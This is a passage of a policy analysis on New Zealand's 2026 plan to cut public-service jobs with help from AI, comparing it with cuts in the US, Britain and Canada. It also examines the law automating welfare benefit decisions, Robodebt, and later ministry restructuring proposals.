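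The administration had also expected to need much less office space, but it ended only about a third of the leases it had planned to, according to Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026). One employee said the division had lost nearly half of its workforce "but retained 100% of the work". Employees have an interest in saying so, but agencies that occupy the buildings also told the GAO about delays, which supports this account. The GAO interviewed only five of these agencies.

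GSA has since begun to rehire. In late 2025 the buildings division invited about 400 laid-off employees back, and in April 2026 it announced plans to hire 400 people within six months. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis* that the head of the procurement arm said in November that it aimed to recruit 1,000 people, many at entry level. Some of those recruits will do new work, because the procurement arm also wants to take on more purchasing and more customers. The buildings division's hiring is therefore better evidence that the agency had cut too far.

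### The American tax agency

The IRS is a closer parallel to New Zealand, because its political leaders expected AI to help make up for the cuts. In May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would offset at least part of the staff losses, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*. By then the agency had lost some of the staff who were supposed to deliver that boom.

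The GAO found that one IRS research unit, among the agency's most active users of AI, had lost 63 people who worked on AI full-time or part-time. Half of the chief technology officer's AI team left, and the agency paused or stopped supporting 10 of the team's 11 projects. The IRS listed 129 uses of AI, up from 10 in 2022. About 80% of its AI projects in mid-2025 involved contractors, but the office that handles contracts had lost over 40% of its staff.

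Staff cuts can also make a working AI system less useful. The IRS has a model that selects tax returns for audit, and an official told the GAO that the agency might shelve it because too few people remained to do the audits. Fewer audits also produce less data for training later models.

Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, disagrees that the cuts did harm. FedScoop reported that he told the Senate the 2026 filing season, from January to April, was the "most successful" in history, largely because of investment in technology. If he is right, the IRS is the best available counterexample to the union's claim, since it lost twice the share of staff that New Zealand plans to cut.

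Other evidence makes this doubtful. The Tax Adviser, citing the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reported that the number of paper returns waiting for staff to handle them rose from 52,293 in December 2024 to 294,052 a year later, well above the 182,000 of December 2019. A long government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 probably added to the backlog, which also built up before the season that Bisignano praised. But Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts* reported that a project to scan paper returns, which was expected to reduce the effect of losing staff, was already running late.

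The IRS also filled gaps with people, moving almost 1,200 workers into taxpayer services after more than 11,000 had left that division, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA*. The filing season may therefore have gone well partly because the IRS did less of the work those employees used to do.

### Britain

Britain has promised savings from AI, but its civil service is still growing. It had 523,185 full-time-equivalent staff in June 2026, 1.2% more than a year earlier. Several governments have pledged to shrink it, yet numbers have fallen in only three quarters since mid-2016. The department that leads on digital government grew by 7.2% over the year, faster than any other. The tax department, HM Revenue and Customs, added the most people (4,165).

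The UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025), the main official account of expected savings, sets out gains of almost £14 billion a year by 2028/29, with digital technology and AI among the common themes. The Home Office, for example, expects £380 million a year from changes to its structure and workforce. It plans to use AI to reduce manual work so that staff can focus on more complex tasks. But the savings also depend on removing duplication and controlling recruitment, and the Home Office gives no separate figure for AI.

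Much of the £14 billion does not depend on cutting jobs. The British definition of efficiency covers both producing the same with fewer resources and producing more with the same resources. Health accounts for about two-thirds of the total, and the National Health Service will put its share back into care. The tax department plans gains worth 13.1% of its budget, the highest proportion of any department, and under this definition it can achieve them while employing more people.

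Separate cuts to administration budgets could eliminate more jobs. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economic research institute, calculated that administrative staff numbers would have to fall by 18%. Civil Service World's *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates* reports that the Institute for Government put that at 29,000 to 40,000 jobs, or roughly 6% to 8% of the civil service. Both estimates are based on the budgets, not on what AI can do. The IFS also warned that such cuts do not automatically raise productivity, because worse central IT or procurement could hold back front-line services.

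In Britain, Keir Starmer's government removed a cap on headcount after the 2024 election and set savings targets in money instead, an approach the Institute for Government calls "pounds not people". A department that saves money by finding a cheaper supplier can keep its staff. New Zealand's ministers set both a budget and a staff limit, so a department may have to cut staff even if it makes the savings elsewhere.

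Dunton (2026) reports in *Healey sets October date for Autumn Budget* that Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, has linked a smaller civil service to moving power from central government to the regions. In October 2026 his chancellor, John Healey, also promised a "digital overhaul" of government to reduce spending, Pye (2026) reported in *Budget 2026*. The Institute for Government gave its view of the plans in the headline *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts*. The plans are too recent to have produced results.

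### Canada

Canada's government linked job cuts to AI more directly. In its 2025 Budget, it promised to raise productivity by "rightsizing", cutting red tape and waste, and "adopting AI at scale". It planned to reduce the federal workforce to about 330,000 by 2028/29, partly by not replacing people who leave.

Canada may not be able to tell whether AI makes up for the lost staff. A working group recommended measuring productivity across the public sector. The government is not considering this "at this time" because it has other priorities, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Working Group on Public Service Productivity*.

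The government intends to develop a consistent way to measure how individual uses of AI affect productivity. That could show, for instance, that a tool halves the time needed to summarise a file, but not whether a department with 10% fewer people still does as much for the public. The time saved might go into other tasks, or the department might have dropped some services.

### Telling a cause from a justification

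The simplest clue to whether AI caused a job cut is the order of events. A department may introduce a system, find that fewer staff are needed and then leave vacancies unfilled. Older technology probably replaced staff this way in New Zealand, where clerical jobs declined between 2007 and 2017. Britain's welfare and tax departments, which process large numbers of similar cases, also employ fewer people than in 2010, though automation is only one possible reason. The American cuts and the Canadian plan did not follow this order.

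The IRS, by contrast, lost jobs first, and its leaders expected AI to fill the gap. Canada's and New Zealand's plans carry the same risk, because both governments decided how far to shrink the workforce before anyone had shown that AI could do the work. Such a plan can succeed if the technology is ready in time, but otherwise the remaining staff have to work harder or the public gets less service.

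An employer can also decide on cuts first and name AI as the reason later, as Britain's Department for Business and Trade may have done. In September 2025 the unions Prospect and the FDA said the department planned to cut its worldwide staff by 20% and had not answered requests for the rationale, according to Bectu (2025), which is part of Prospect. By July 2026 the department's restructure was labelled "AI-enabled", which the FDA criticised in Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026). The department's own trial of Copilot had found no robust evidence of higher productivity. However, managers may have had AI in mind from the start without telling the unions, and the later restructure may go beyond the original cuts.

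An employer's own explanation for job cuts is weak evidence of whether AI caused them. Managers have a reason to cite AI rather than a shortage of money, because it makes a cut sound like modernisation. Most executives in the survey Mitchell described had seen no effect on productivity, so a company that says AI has replaced its staff should be able to show what changed. Several kinds of evidence would help show whether AI caused a cut or was used to justify it.

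| Evidence | If AI made the posts unnecessary | If AI is mainly a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The system did the work before managers chose the posts | Managers set the number first and looked for systems later |
| Jobs affected | Mostly those whose tasks the system performs | Jobs across the organisation, or those of whoever chose to leave |
| Output | The office handles as many cases, with no more errors or delays | Backlogs grow or the office drops some of its work |
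| Comparison | Similar offices without the system kept their staff | Similar offices without the system made the same cuts |
| Later staffing | The posts stay empty | The employer rehires, borrows staff or pays contractors |

Comparison with similar offices is the most useful of these, because an office with a budget cut but no AI shows the effect of the cut alone. Any single sign can mislead. An employer may rehire to handle new work, and a backlog may have another cause, such as the American shutdown.

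Both explanations can also be partly true. A shortage of money may prompt a department to cut 100 posts, and AI may allow it to manage without 30 of them. AI would then have played a part, but it would be wrong to say that it had replaced 100 people.

### How far the union's claim holds

The PSA's claim of June 2026 fits the evidence from these three countries well. The American government has cut far more people than New Zealand plans to, so the size of New Zealand's cut is not unprecedented. But the American government has not shown that AI replaced those people, and GSA, one of its keenest users of AI, is hiring again. These cases also don't contradict the union's earlier claim that no government had already replaced staff with AI on this scale.

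These cases are much less useful for predicting what AI will be able to do by 2029. Most of the American departures happened in 2025, when AI agents were less capable than they are now, and they depended mainly on who chose to leave, not on which jobs AI could do. A badly planned cut can fail even if the technology is good enough. Governments that do not measure productivity could also miss a success as easily as a failure.

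The union expects ministers to show that AI can do the work before they cut staff, because the public suffers if they are wrong. Sir Brian Roche replies that the present system is also expensive, and that departments that wait for proof will not change. He thinks those who want to keep 64,000 staff must also justify the cost.

It is reasonable to assign the burden of proof according to how easily a government can reverse a mistake. If New Zealand cuts too slowly, it pays salaries for longer than necessary but can still cut later. Cutting too fast is harder to reverse, because the government can advertise the posts again but can't as easily recover the experience of the people who left. One employee of the American buildings division thought it would take a decade to recover from the "brain drain". This reasoning favours the union where work depends on long experience or where errors could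 harm people. Roche's case is stronger for routine office work, where a department can test a system for a few months and monitor the backlog before leaving posts empty. However, New Zealand's budget cuts take effect on fixed dates whether or not a department has finished such a test.

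## Why did automated welfare decisions become part of the argument?

On 29 May 2026, ten days after ministers announced the job target, Parliament passed a law that lets the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) automate far more decisions about benefits. In its 4 June statement, *Government Cuts* (2026), the PSA compared the law to Robodebt, the Australian scheme that billed hundreds of thousands of people for false debts.

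The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill predated the job target. The Ministry of Social Development set out the proposal in February 2025, in its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025), and planned to introduce a bill that August. The government eventually took the bill through all three readings in one day. It used urgency, which skips the select committee stage where the public can comment, as Crimp explained in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*. The Governor-General signed the bill on 4 June, the day of the union's statement, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

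### What the law allows

MSD defines an automated decision as one in which no person has any substantial involvement. As of 2023, Parliament had authorised such decisions only for some child support payments, though it later added a few other uses. The new power in the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* is much wider. It lets MSD approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under all the legislation MSD administers, including pension law, and in welfare programmes that exist outside legislation.

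The government has not fully explained why MSD needed such a broad power. Officials redacted most of the impact statement's definition of the problem, citing the protection for legal advice. The visible parts show that MSD was already automating some decisions that the law left to an official's discretion, and that it lacked clear authority to do so outside child support. Officials called the proposed changes "remediation", so the bill was probably meant partly to give existing practice clearer legal authority. The Ministry of Social Development's *Addendum to Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* also supports this reading, as it describes most of the later additions as codifying what the ministry already did.

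### Decisions that go against the beneficiary

Automated decisions can reduce or stop a payment as well as continue it. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a disclosure statement for Parliament, lists three processes in which the ministry would use them.

| Process | What the system does | What staff decide | Start in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
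| Yearly review of a benefit | Continues the benefit if the person confirms that nothing has changed; suspends it if they miss the deadline | Cases where something has changed, and some where nothing has changed for three years | From 1 July, in stages |
| Child turning 18 | Removes the child from the caregiver's benefit if the caregiver does not reply | Whether a child still in education stays on the benefit, and for how long | 4 September |
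| Medical review | Accepts some new medical certificates if nothing has changed; suspends the benefit if none arrives | Other certificates and changes in a person's condition | 30 November |

MSD must normally give people at least 20 working days' notice before a deadline. People with a good reason can ask for more time, but usually only before the deadline. If someone still does not respond within eight weeks of the suspension, or two years for some pensions, MSD must cancel the benefit. For many benefits, MSD must also suspend most of the person's other assistance, so missing one review can stop several payments.

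The first new use began on 1 July, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). It covers two payments for people raising children whose parents have died or cannot look after them. The system can continue or suspend these payments.

If a caregiver does not reply, MSD now removes the child from the benefit at 18, where it used to keep the child on until the end of the year. It expected this change to save NZ$20.5 million over five years, the only saving from the bill itself. Most of that money must come from benefit payments, not salaries, because officials thought the new process might take more staff time.

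The National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) stated that the bill did not affect eligibility settings. People in the same circumstances may still qualify for the same help, but they are now more likely to lose it if they fail to reply. In the impact statement, officials listed more suspensions and cancellations as one source of savings from the wider automation package.

### Safeguards and rights of review

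The law requires MSD to have an Automated Decision-Making Standard, which sets rules for its own systems. Under the current version, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) of 7 May, the ministry must check a system for accuracy and bias before using it. If MSD cannot reduce bias enough, it must put a person back into the process. It must also publish which decisions it automates, and tell each affected person who is accountable and how to challenge the result.

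When someone challenges an automated decision, people have to review it, and they can correct it and consider facts that the system did not. A beneficiary can also go to a benefits review committee, then to an appeal authority and the courts. But nobody has to check a suspension before the payment stops, so a beneficiary may have to go without the money while showing that the system was wrong.

MSD largely supervises itself. It writes the standard, although it must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission, and it approves its own systems. The chief executive can allow exceptions, and the manager responsible for a process can accept any remaining risk of bias.

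The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, which advises departments on drafting laws, raised the risks of such a broad new power in October 2025, and MSD strengthened the safeguards in response. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power.

The Privacy Commissioner (2025) had already warned about an earlier bill in January of that year, pointing out that New Zealand's Privacy Act has no specific protections against automated decisions. The office wanted MSD to review its standard before a smaller expansion of automation in July 2025, but the ministry did not issue the revised version until ten months after that date.

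Ministry of Justice officials were still preparing the Attorney-General's advice on the Bill of Rights when MSD completed its disclosure on 7 May. MSD expected the bill to have no significant implications for those rights.

### AI or fixed rules

News reports described the law as allowing AI to make benefit decisions. The Ministry of Social Development said it would not use generative AI such as ChatGPT, and *Modernising our processes* (2026), from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, says the change is for "rules-based" decisions. None of the three processes needs AI. An ordinary program can check whether a form arrived by a certain date.

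The law's clause on automation does not restrict the type of technology MSD can use, and the ministry's standard covers machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by people. MSD could introduce AI later without asking Parliament again, as long as the system met the standard. The promise not to use generative AI is ministry policy, which the ministry can change.

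In August 2025, the Ministry of Social Development (2025) said it did not use automated decisions to detect fraud or to penalise beneficiaries who break the rules. When Parliament was considering the earlier bill, opponents feared that it would let AI cut benefits, according to RNZ (2025). The ministry said it had no plan to do this, but the 2026 law is broad enough to allow it.

### The ministers' case and the objections

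Social Development Minister Louise Upston said automation would reduce delays, errors and unnecessary debt, and give staff more time to help people, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). Scott Simpson, who introduced the bill, said the Ministry of Social Development made millions of decisions a year and its staff spent too much time on administration. At a parliamentary hearing in June, officials called automation a "no-brainer", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026).

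Their case is strong for simple decisions in a person's favour. MSD automatically grants the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs, to more than 900,000 people. Officials estimated that doing this by hand would take about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks, or roughly 90 for a full year. Automating changes to child support saved the ministry from hiring about 150 more people. The ministry also used automation to process more than 400,000 medical certificates for one benefit in a year.

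These figures show that automation can replace a lot of office work, but not that AI can replace 8,700 public servants. The systems follow fixed rules, and MSD was using them before the job target's December 2025 starting date, so it has already had those savings. In its disclosure, the ministry expected the new law to reduce the burden on front-line staff, but did not say how many posts it could cut.

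Ingrid Leary, a Labour MP, told Parliament that the government was using automation to replace staff who might lose their jobs after the Budget. That was not the reason for the bill, since the Ministry of Social Development had proposed it 15 months before ministers announced the target. The bill may still have that effect. The ministry planned to use the time saved to talk with beneficiaries about finding work, but with NZ$470 million of budget cuts due from July 2027, it could leave posts vacant instead.

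The opposition parties also objected to the process. Helen White, another Labour MP, said the blanked-out impact statement made it very difficult to know what was going on. In *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech objected to the lack of public submissions. The ministry had originally planned to introduce the bill 11 months before the new system's July start date, so that date was not a major obstacle to consultation.

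Ricardo Menéndez March of the Green Party called the law a "carte blanche expansion" of the Ministry of Social Development's powers. The powers do cover nearly every decision the ministry makes, but it had announced much narrower uses. In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026), Menéndez March also called automation "a deliberate choice" to make it harder for people to get help. The automatic Winter Energy Payment is a counterexample, because people receive it without applying.

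The PSA's objection was partly about staffing. By August, it was responding to errors in benefit payments by arguing that job cuts had left MSD unable to monitor its automated systems properly (*Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts*, 2026). Having fewer staff would matter most when a system went wrong, because people have to answer calls, review challenges and restore payments.

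### Robodebt

The Australian government began Robodebt in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, because their payment depended on what they earned in that fortnight, while the tax office held figures for the whole year. Robodebt compared the two and, when they didn't seem to match, often divided the person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights. The government stopped relying on this averaging, the scheme's main method, in late 2019.

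This works for someone with a steady wage but not for someone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job, claims a benefit and earns nothing for the next 13. The system averages her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work. She appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income from the welfare agency, although she reported everything correctly.

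The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. In a simplified example, a benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. If the system wrongly assumed that the recipient earned A$1,000 a fortnight, it would reduce the benefit by A$400. Over 13 fortnights, it would bill the recipient for A$5,200 that they did not owe.

Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated such a mismatch themselves, for example by asking an employer for payroll records. The scheme removed most of that work and left people to prove they owed nothing, sometimes by finding payslips several years old. If they could not do so or did not reply, the government used the average.

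The scheme issued more than 440,000 incorrect debts, according to New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner. The Australian government demanded over A$1.7 billion and collected about A$750 million before agreeing to repay it. A court approved A$112 million in compensation in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might not be lawful, but officials left the problem out of the proposal that went to Cabinet. From 2017 members of an appeals tribunal rejected debts based on averages. The government repaid or recalculated individual debts but continued the scheme. The commission found that Robodebt had made people feel like criminals and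 had contributed to suicides.

### How far the comparison holds

New Zealand's law does not repeat the error at the centre of Robodebt, because none of the three announced processes averages a person's income or creates a debt from old tax records. When a beneficiary reports a change, a staff member assesses it. MSD also asked Parliament for authority to automate decisions, whereas Australian officials went ahead despite legal warnings. The PSA was therefore wrong to say the government was going down "the same path".

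Robodebt is relevant because it caused great harm without AI, using a calculation that anyone could do on paper. MSD's assurance that it will use only simple rules, not generative AI, therefore does not answer the union's concern. A simple rule may be wrong, or right for most people but wrong for a minority, and a computer will apply it to all of them.

Both systems also count a missing reply against the person. Robodebt treated it as confirmation of the debt, and MSD's system treats it as a reason to stop paying. A person may fail to reply because they no longer need the benefit, but also because they are ill or have moved house. Officials acknowledged in the impact statement that some disabled people might find it hard to respond in time. The law provides exceptions for circumstances such as a long hospital stay, but these exceptions only help if MSD has up-to-date information.

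A wrongful suspension is in some ways easier to correct than a Robodebt notice, because the person quickly notices that the money has stopped and only has to answer questions about their present circumstances. But a beneficiary may need the payment for that week's rent or food, while many people who received Robodebt notices were no longer on a benefit.

The most direct protection would be for a person to review each case before a payment stops. According to the Australia Institute (2025), the Australian MP Helen Haines supported a bill in August 2025 that would require a person to check any debt above A$2,000, or any decision to cancel a payment, before it took effect. New Zealand requires human review only after someone challenges a decision. Checking first would use some of the staff time that automation saves, and automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output, could make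 the check less effective. But an official who telephoned people before suspending their payments would catch some mistakes that a computer could not.

Rights of appeal are not enough to stop a faulty system. Australians had them too, but each successful appeal corrected only one debt. The royal commission recommended publishing the rules that automated systems follow, so that experts could examine them, and giving a public body the power to audit those systems. New Zealand's standard requires MSD to explain how it makes automated decisions and to monitor the results, but it does not provide for an independent auditor who could tell the ministry that the same mistake was affecting thousands of people.

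The Maxim Institute advised against replacing officials altogether in decisions about people's rights. An automatic suspension does this, even if the rule leaves little for an official to judge. The union could have made a reasonable case for more human involvement without the comparison with Robodebt.

### Māori data and the Treaty of Waitangi

On 4 June, the union also raised Māori data sovereignty, which extends to data about Māori language, culture and resources. Individual privacy rights do not fully protect it, because a system can produce conclusions about a whole community without revealing anyone's identity.

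In the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the Crown promised chiefs continued authority over their lands, villages and taonga, or treasures. Supporters of Māori data sovereignty consider data a taonga, so they say the government should share control of it instead of only keeping it secure. Governments have also accepted broader principles based on the Treaty, including a duty to actively protect Māori interests.

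The new law does little to change who controls Māori data, since the Ministry of Social Development's yearly reviews mostly involve asking people to confirm information the ministry already holds. The union's warning about data sovereignty would be stronger if the ministry trained a machine learning system on beneficiaries' records and used it to make decisions about Māori.

The union's claim that automated decisions threaten Treaty obligations has better support, some of it from MSD officials. They noted that Māori are overrepresented among people on benefits and that the ministry had not specifically consulted Māori on the proposals. In the impact statement, they expected automation to comply with the Treaty if it had the right safeguards, but conceded that the principles of active protection and equity "may not be satisfied" because the system would treat everyone the same. Fifteen months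 later, MSD repeated most of that passage in its disclosure to Parliament but left out the concession.

If letters and online messages reach some communities less reliably, setting the same deadline for everyone will lead to more suspensions in those communities. Oriini Kaipara, an MP for Te Pāti Māori (the Māori Party), told Parliament that "technology isn't neutral when the system itself is unequal". She also said Māori had received a disproportionate share of benefit sanctions in the past.

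Automation could also help Māori. Some young Māori mothers have said that applying for support in person is stressful and stigmatising, and MSD suggested that automatic payments could spare them this. Waatea News' *Welfare Warning* (2026) made a similar point, but added that the gains depended on accurate information, fair rules and access to a person when a case did not fit them. MSD could show whether its system was fair by publishing, for each ethnic group, the number of suspensions and the share it later reversed.

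### The Public Service AI Framework

The government's chief digital officer released the Public Service AI Framework in early 2025 to guide the use of AI across departments. It has five main principles, based on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries:

- AI should benefit people and support inclusive, sustainable development.
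- Agencies should respect human rights, privacy and fairness.
- They should be open about their use of AI and able to explain its results.
- Systems should be safe and secure.
- People should remain accountable for what the systems do.

The framework is guidance, so a department that ignores it does not break the law. It also concerns AI, so simple automation like MSD's three processes may fall outside it. MSD's own standard offers beneficiaries more protection, because the law requires the ministry to keep it in force and requires it to cover human oversight. A department that adopts AI to meet the job target may have no comparable legal duty.

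## Which jobs have gone since, and has AI taken over their work?

The largest restructurings announced since June 2026 were still proposals or warnings at the end of November. Agencies and the union attributed them to tight budgets and reorganisation, and neither identified an AI system that had taken over the work. The latest official count, 63,912 full-time equivalent staff, is for the end of June, so it does not show how many jobs have gone since. The Public Service Commission usually publishes the September count in mid or late December.

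On 19 May, the day of Nicola Willis's speech, the Treasury, the prime minister's department and the Commission wrote to about 40 chief executives about the plan. The Treasury sent them another letter on "next steps" for reducing staff on 29 May, the day after the Budget. But the Ministry for Regulation (2026) told an enquirer on 30 June that it had made no decisions about its own workforce. In reply to a similar request, the Public Service Commission (2026) said ministers had asked chief executives to work through the reforms "over time". Yet the Commission was already consulting some of its own staff about a proposed change, as Tilo reported in *Public Service Commission proposes changes in its DEI team* (2026). This is consistent with its reply if that change was separate from the job target.

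### How a department removes a post

The Employment Relations Act 2000 requires employers to consult employees before making a decision that could end their jobs. A department therefore starts with a written proposal that lists the posts it wants to "disestablish", or abolish, and any it wants to create. Staff must receive the relevant information and have a real chance to comment. In a proposal from an earlier round of cuts, for example, MBIE gave staff organisation charts and asked them to report any mistakes, so that managers could decide with correct information.

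The chief executive then makes the decision, which may differ from the proposal. The Public Service Commission's *Agency Change Activity as at 13 June 2024* (2024) describes a ministry that proposed to remove 271 positions and create 137, a net loss of 134. After consultation it removed 247 and created 124, a net loss of 123. It also invited affected staff to apply for voluntary redundancy.

A person whose post is abolished may move to a similar one, apply for one of the new posts or leave with redundancy pay. The law sets no minimum payment, so the amount depends on the employment agreement. A restructuring that also creates posts can abolish far more than the net reduction, and the number of people made redundant can be lower than either figure.

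The table lists the proposals for which role counts are available. The figures include permanent and fixed-term roles, some of them vacant.

| Agency or team | Date of proposal | Roles before | Roles after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation department's communications team | 20 August | 83 | 55 | 34% |
| Ministry for Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport | 14 October | 1,675 | 1,275 | 24% |
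| Government Digital Delivery Agency | 11 November | 172 | 114 | 34% |

The smallest case is a department's proposal to cut its communications team to 55 roles. The Public Service Association described the proposal in a release and blamed the government's squeeze on public spending. According to the release, the department would abolish 33 permanent positions and create 37, let 25 fixed-term posts end and add three, but those changes would leave 65 roles. The total of 55 is correct if the department planned 27 new permanent positions, so 37 is probably a misprint. AI can draft much of what a communications team writes, but the union did not report that the department planned to use it that way. The department expected to make its decision on 25 September.

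### The new super-ministry

The Ministry for Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport (MCERT) opened on 1 July. Fifteen weeks later it proposed cutting 400 of its 1,675 roles by April 2027. *Newly launched ministry proposes to cut 400 jobs* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 365 of those roles were already vacant. Jeremy Lightfoot, the chief executive, said the ministry had deliberately left vacancies unfilled so that fewer people would lose their jobs.

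The proposal would cut a quarter of the ministry's roles. The PSA described this as a quarter of its workforce, but 365 roles were vacant. About 1,310 were filled, and the new structure would have 1,275 roles, so the net loss of filled roles would be about 35, or less than 3%. RNZ (2025) put the combined staff of the merging agencies at around 1,300 in December 2025, so the workforce had hardly changed size since then.

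Abolishing the vacant posts does not bring the public service closer to its target of 55,000 staff, because the Commission counts people in work, not posts. It only stops the ministry from filling those posts later.

The restructure would disrupt far more jobs than the net loss of 35. The union said the ministry would abolish 1,187 permanent roles, 87% of the total, and make staff apply for new ones, according to News Wire's *MCERT super-ministry proposes 400 job cuts before election* (2026). Of the 400 roles to be cut, 288 were permanent and 112 fixed-term, which would leave 1,075 permanent roles and 200 fixed-term ones. The ministry planned to make final decisions in early December, but the union did not expect staff to have their jobs confirmed until February.

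Lightfoot gave a financial reason for the cuts. The ministry has to save NZ$50 million a year by 2028/29, on top of funding cuts it inherited from the agencies it replaced. That is NZ$125,000 a year for each of the 400 roles, a plausible cost for an official's salary and overheads. But removing vacant roles saves money only if the ministry had budgeted to fill them. Lightfoot said the ministry would bring related work and shared services together in five groups. His public explanation did not mention AI.

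The union quoted the ministry's change document, which warned that a smaller ministry could not simply do "the same volume of work in the same way". Duane Leo of the PSA took this as an admission that the ministry could not do the same amount of work. But "in the same way" leaves open whether the ministry could do as much by other methods, which could include AI, so the warning does not establish whether the public will get less.

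Leo also said New Zealanders had been "sold one thing and are getting another". When ministers announced the merger, Judith Collins said it was "not intended as a cost-cutting exercise", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Fears for jobs in 'super ministry'*. She added that the government expected efficiencies "in the medium to long term", and Chris Bishop, one of the ministers responsible, said he would look for savings in the back office. So they had warned of some cuts, but the proposal came in the ministry's fourth month, sooner than "medium to long term" suggests.

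### Inland Revenue

Inland Revenue's cuts are less advanced but could eliminate more jobs. The department has said it will have to shed hundreds of jobs because its budget will fall by 20% over three years, according to the Public Service Association's *PSA says Greens public service announcement necessary to start rebuild* (2026). The baseline cuts in the May plan add up to only 12%. The rest may come from temporary funding running out, but the union did not explain the difference.

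The union attributed the cuts to the budget and did not name any technology that would do the work. Still, Inland Revenue is one of the departments where AI is more likely to replace office work, because it handles very large numbers of similar tax returns and letters. It has also finished replacing its old computer systems, so it could connect AI agents to its records more easily than most departments. But it has already made the savings from shutting down the old systems.

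The Commission attributed the department's recent growth to tax compliance work. Cutting those posts could cost the government more in unpaid tax than it saves in salaries. AI may help choose which taxpayers to investigate, but the American tax agency's experience suggests that people still have to carry out the audits.

### The agency that leads the use of AI

On 11 November, the Public Service Commission told staff at its Government Digital Delivery Agency that it proposed to cut their numbers too. This is the most awkward case for the government's plan, which depends on the technology that the agency leads.

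The Public Service Commission would cut its permanent roles from 158 to 113, according to the PSA's figures in News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third* (2026). Only 24 of the 158 are vacant, so at least 21 filled roles would go. The Commission would also keep only one of its 14 fixed-term positions. The cut is 28% of permanent roles and 34% of all roles, which is why the union described it both as "nearly 30 per cent" and as "nearly a third".

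The agency would also change its work. It would stop delivering digital services itself and give other agencies advice and guidance. The Commission would close the unit that supports several public websites:

- govt.nz, the main entry point for government information
- data.govt.nz, a catalogue of public data
- jobs.govt.nz, which advertises public service vacancies
- marketplace.govt.nz, where businesses register to supply the government

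It would also close the agency's Māori digital and Crown relationships unit and spread that work across the Commission. The Commission's own finance, communications, IT and governance support team would gain 18 roles. Ministers said back-office functions like these had grown too much. Some of the extra work may come from the agency, which moved to the Commission from the Department of Internal Affairs in April.

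The Commission had not publicly answered the union's criticism by 14 November, but it had set out its case for change in July. Sir Brian Roche had asked three people from outside the public service to review how the government delivers digital services. They were Adrian Littlewood, a former chief executive of Auckland Airport, Justin Gray, a former managing director of the IT company Datacom, and Matt Crockett. They found that departments were duplicating each other's digital investments and that the agency had "limited influence over key decisions on funding, design and procurement". Roche said the agency had to be "fit for purpose" because it was essential to transforming the public service. He said the problem lay in the system, not in individuals.

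The November proposal is consistent with that review. An agency that maintains websites has less time to stop 39 departments from buying the same software separately. But the review's finding about influence does not by itself justify a smaller agency. Departments can ignore advice, and an agency that only advises may have even less influence unless ministers give it control over some of the money. The Commission could also have kept the same number of staff and moved them from running websites to overseeing purchases.

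Leo first objected to the timing, because the Commission guides other agencies on how to behave under a caretaker government, the outgoing government that stays in office until a new one is formed. Chief executives normally decide on restructurings, so the Commission could reply that this was not a decision for ministers. Consultation closed on 2 December, and the final structure was not due until mid-April 2027.

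His second objection was that the Commission would lose experience it needed to expand the use of technology. In *PSC proposes slashing team responsible for public sector's digital capability*, the union called the cut "irresponsible" while the government was driving digital transformation. The sums involved support this argument. When the government announced the agency, Collins said buying technology centrally could save up to 30% of a projected NZ$13 billion over five years, or NZ$3.9 billion. If each of the 45 permanent roles costs NZ$150,000 a year, abolishing them saves about NZ$34 million over the same period, or 0.26% of the projected spending. The cut would lose money overall if a weaker agency let departments waste even 0.3% more of their technology budgets, but it would save more than the cost of the roles if a more focused agency prevented a similar amount of waste.

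How much the cut would slow AI adoption depends on who leaves. The union names the website and Māori digital teams, not the staff who run the government's AI work programme. Its account does show that the agency's staffing is shrinking while ministers plan to expand the use of AI. Departments under pressure to adopt AI will need more help choosing and testing systems and negotiating contracts, but the people meant to provide that help may be fewer and busy applying for their own jobs.

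The Commission also did not appear to be replacing the agency's staff with AI. According to the union, it proposed to close the team without making clear who would support the team's websites afterwards. Maintaining websites is largely software work, which AI agents already do well, so a smaller team using them might have been able to run the same sites.

### Payment errors and monitoring shutdowns

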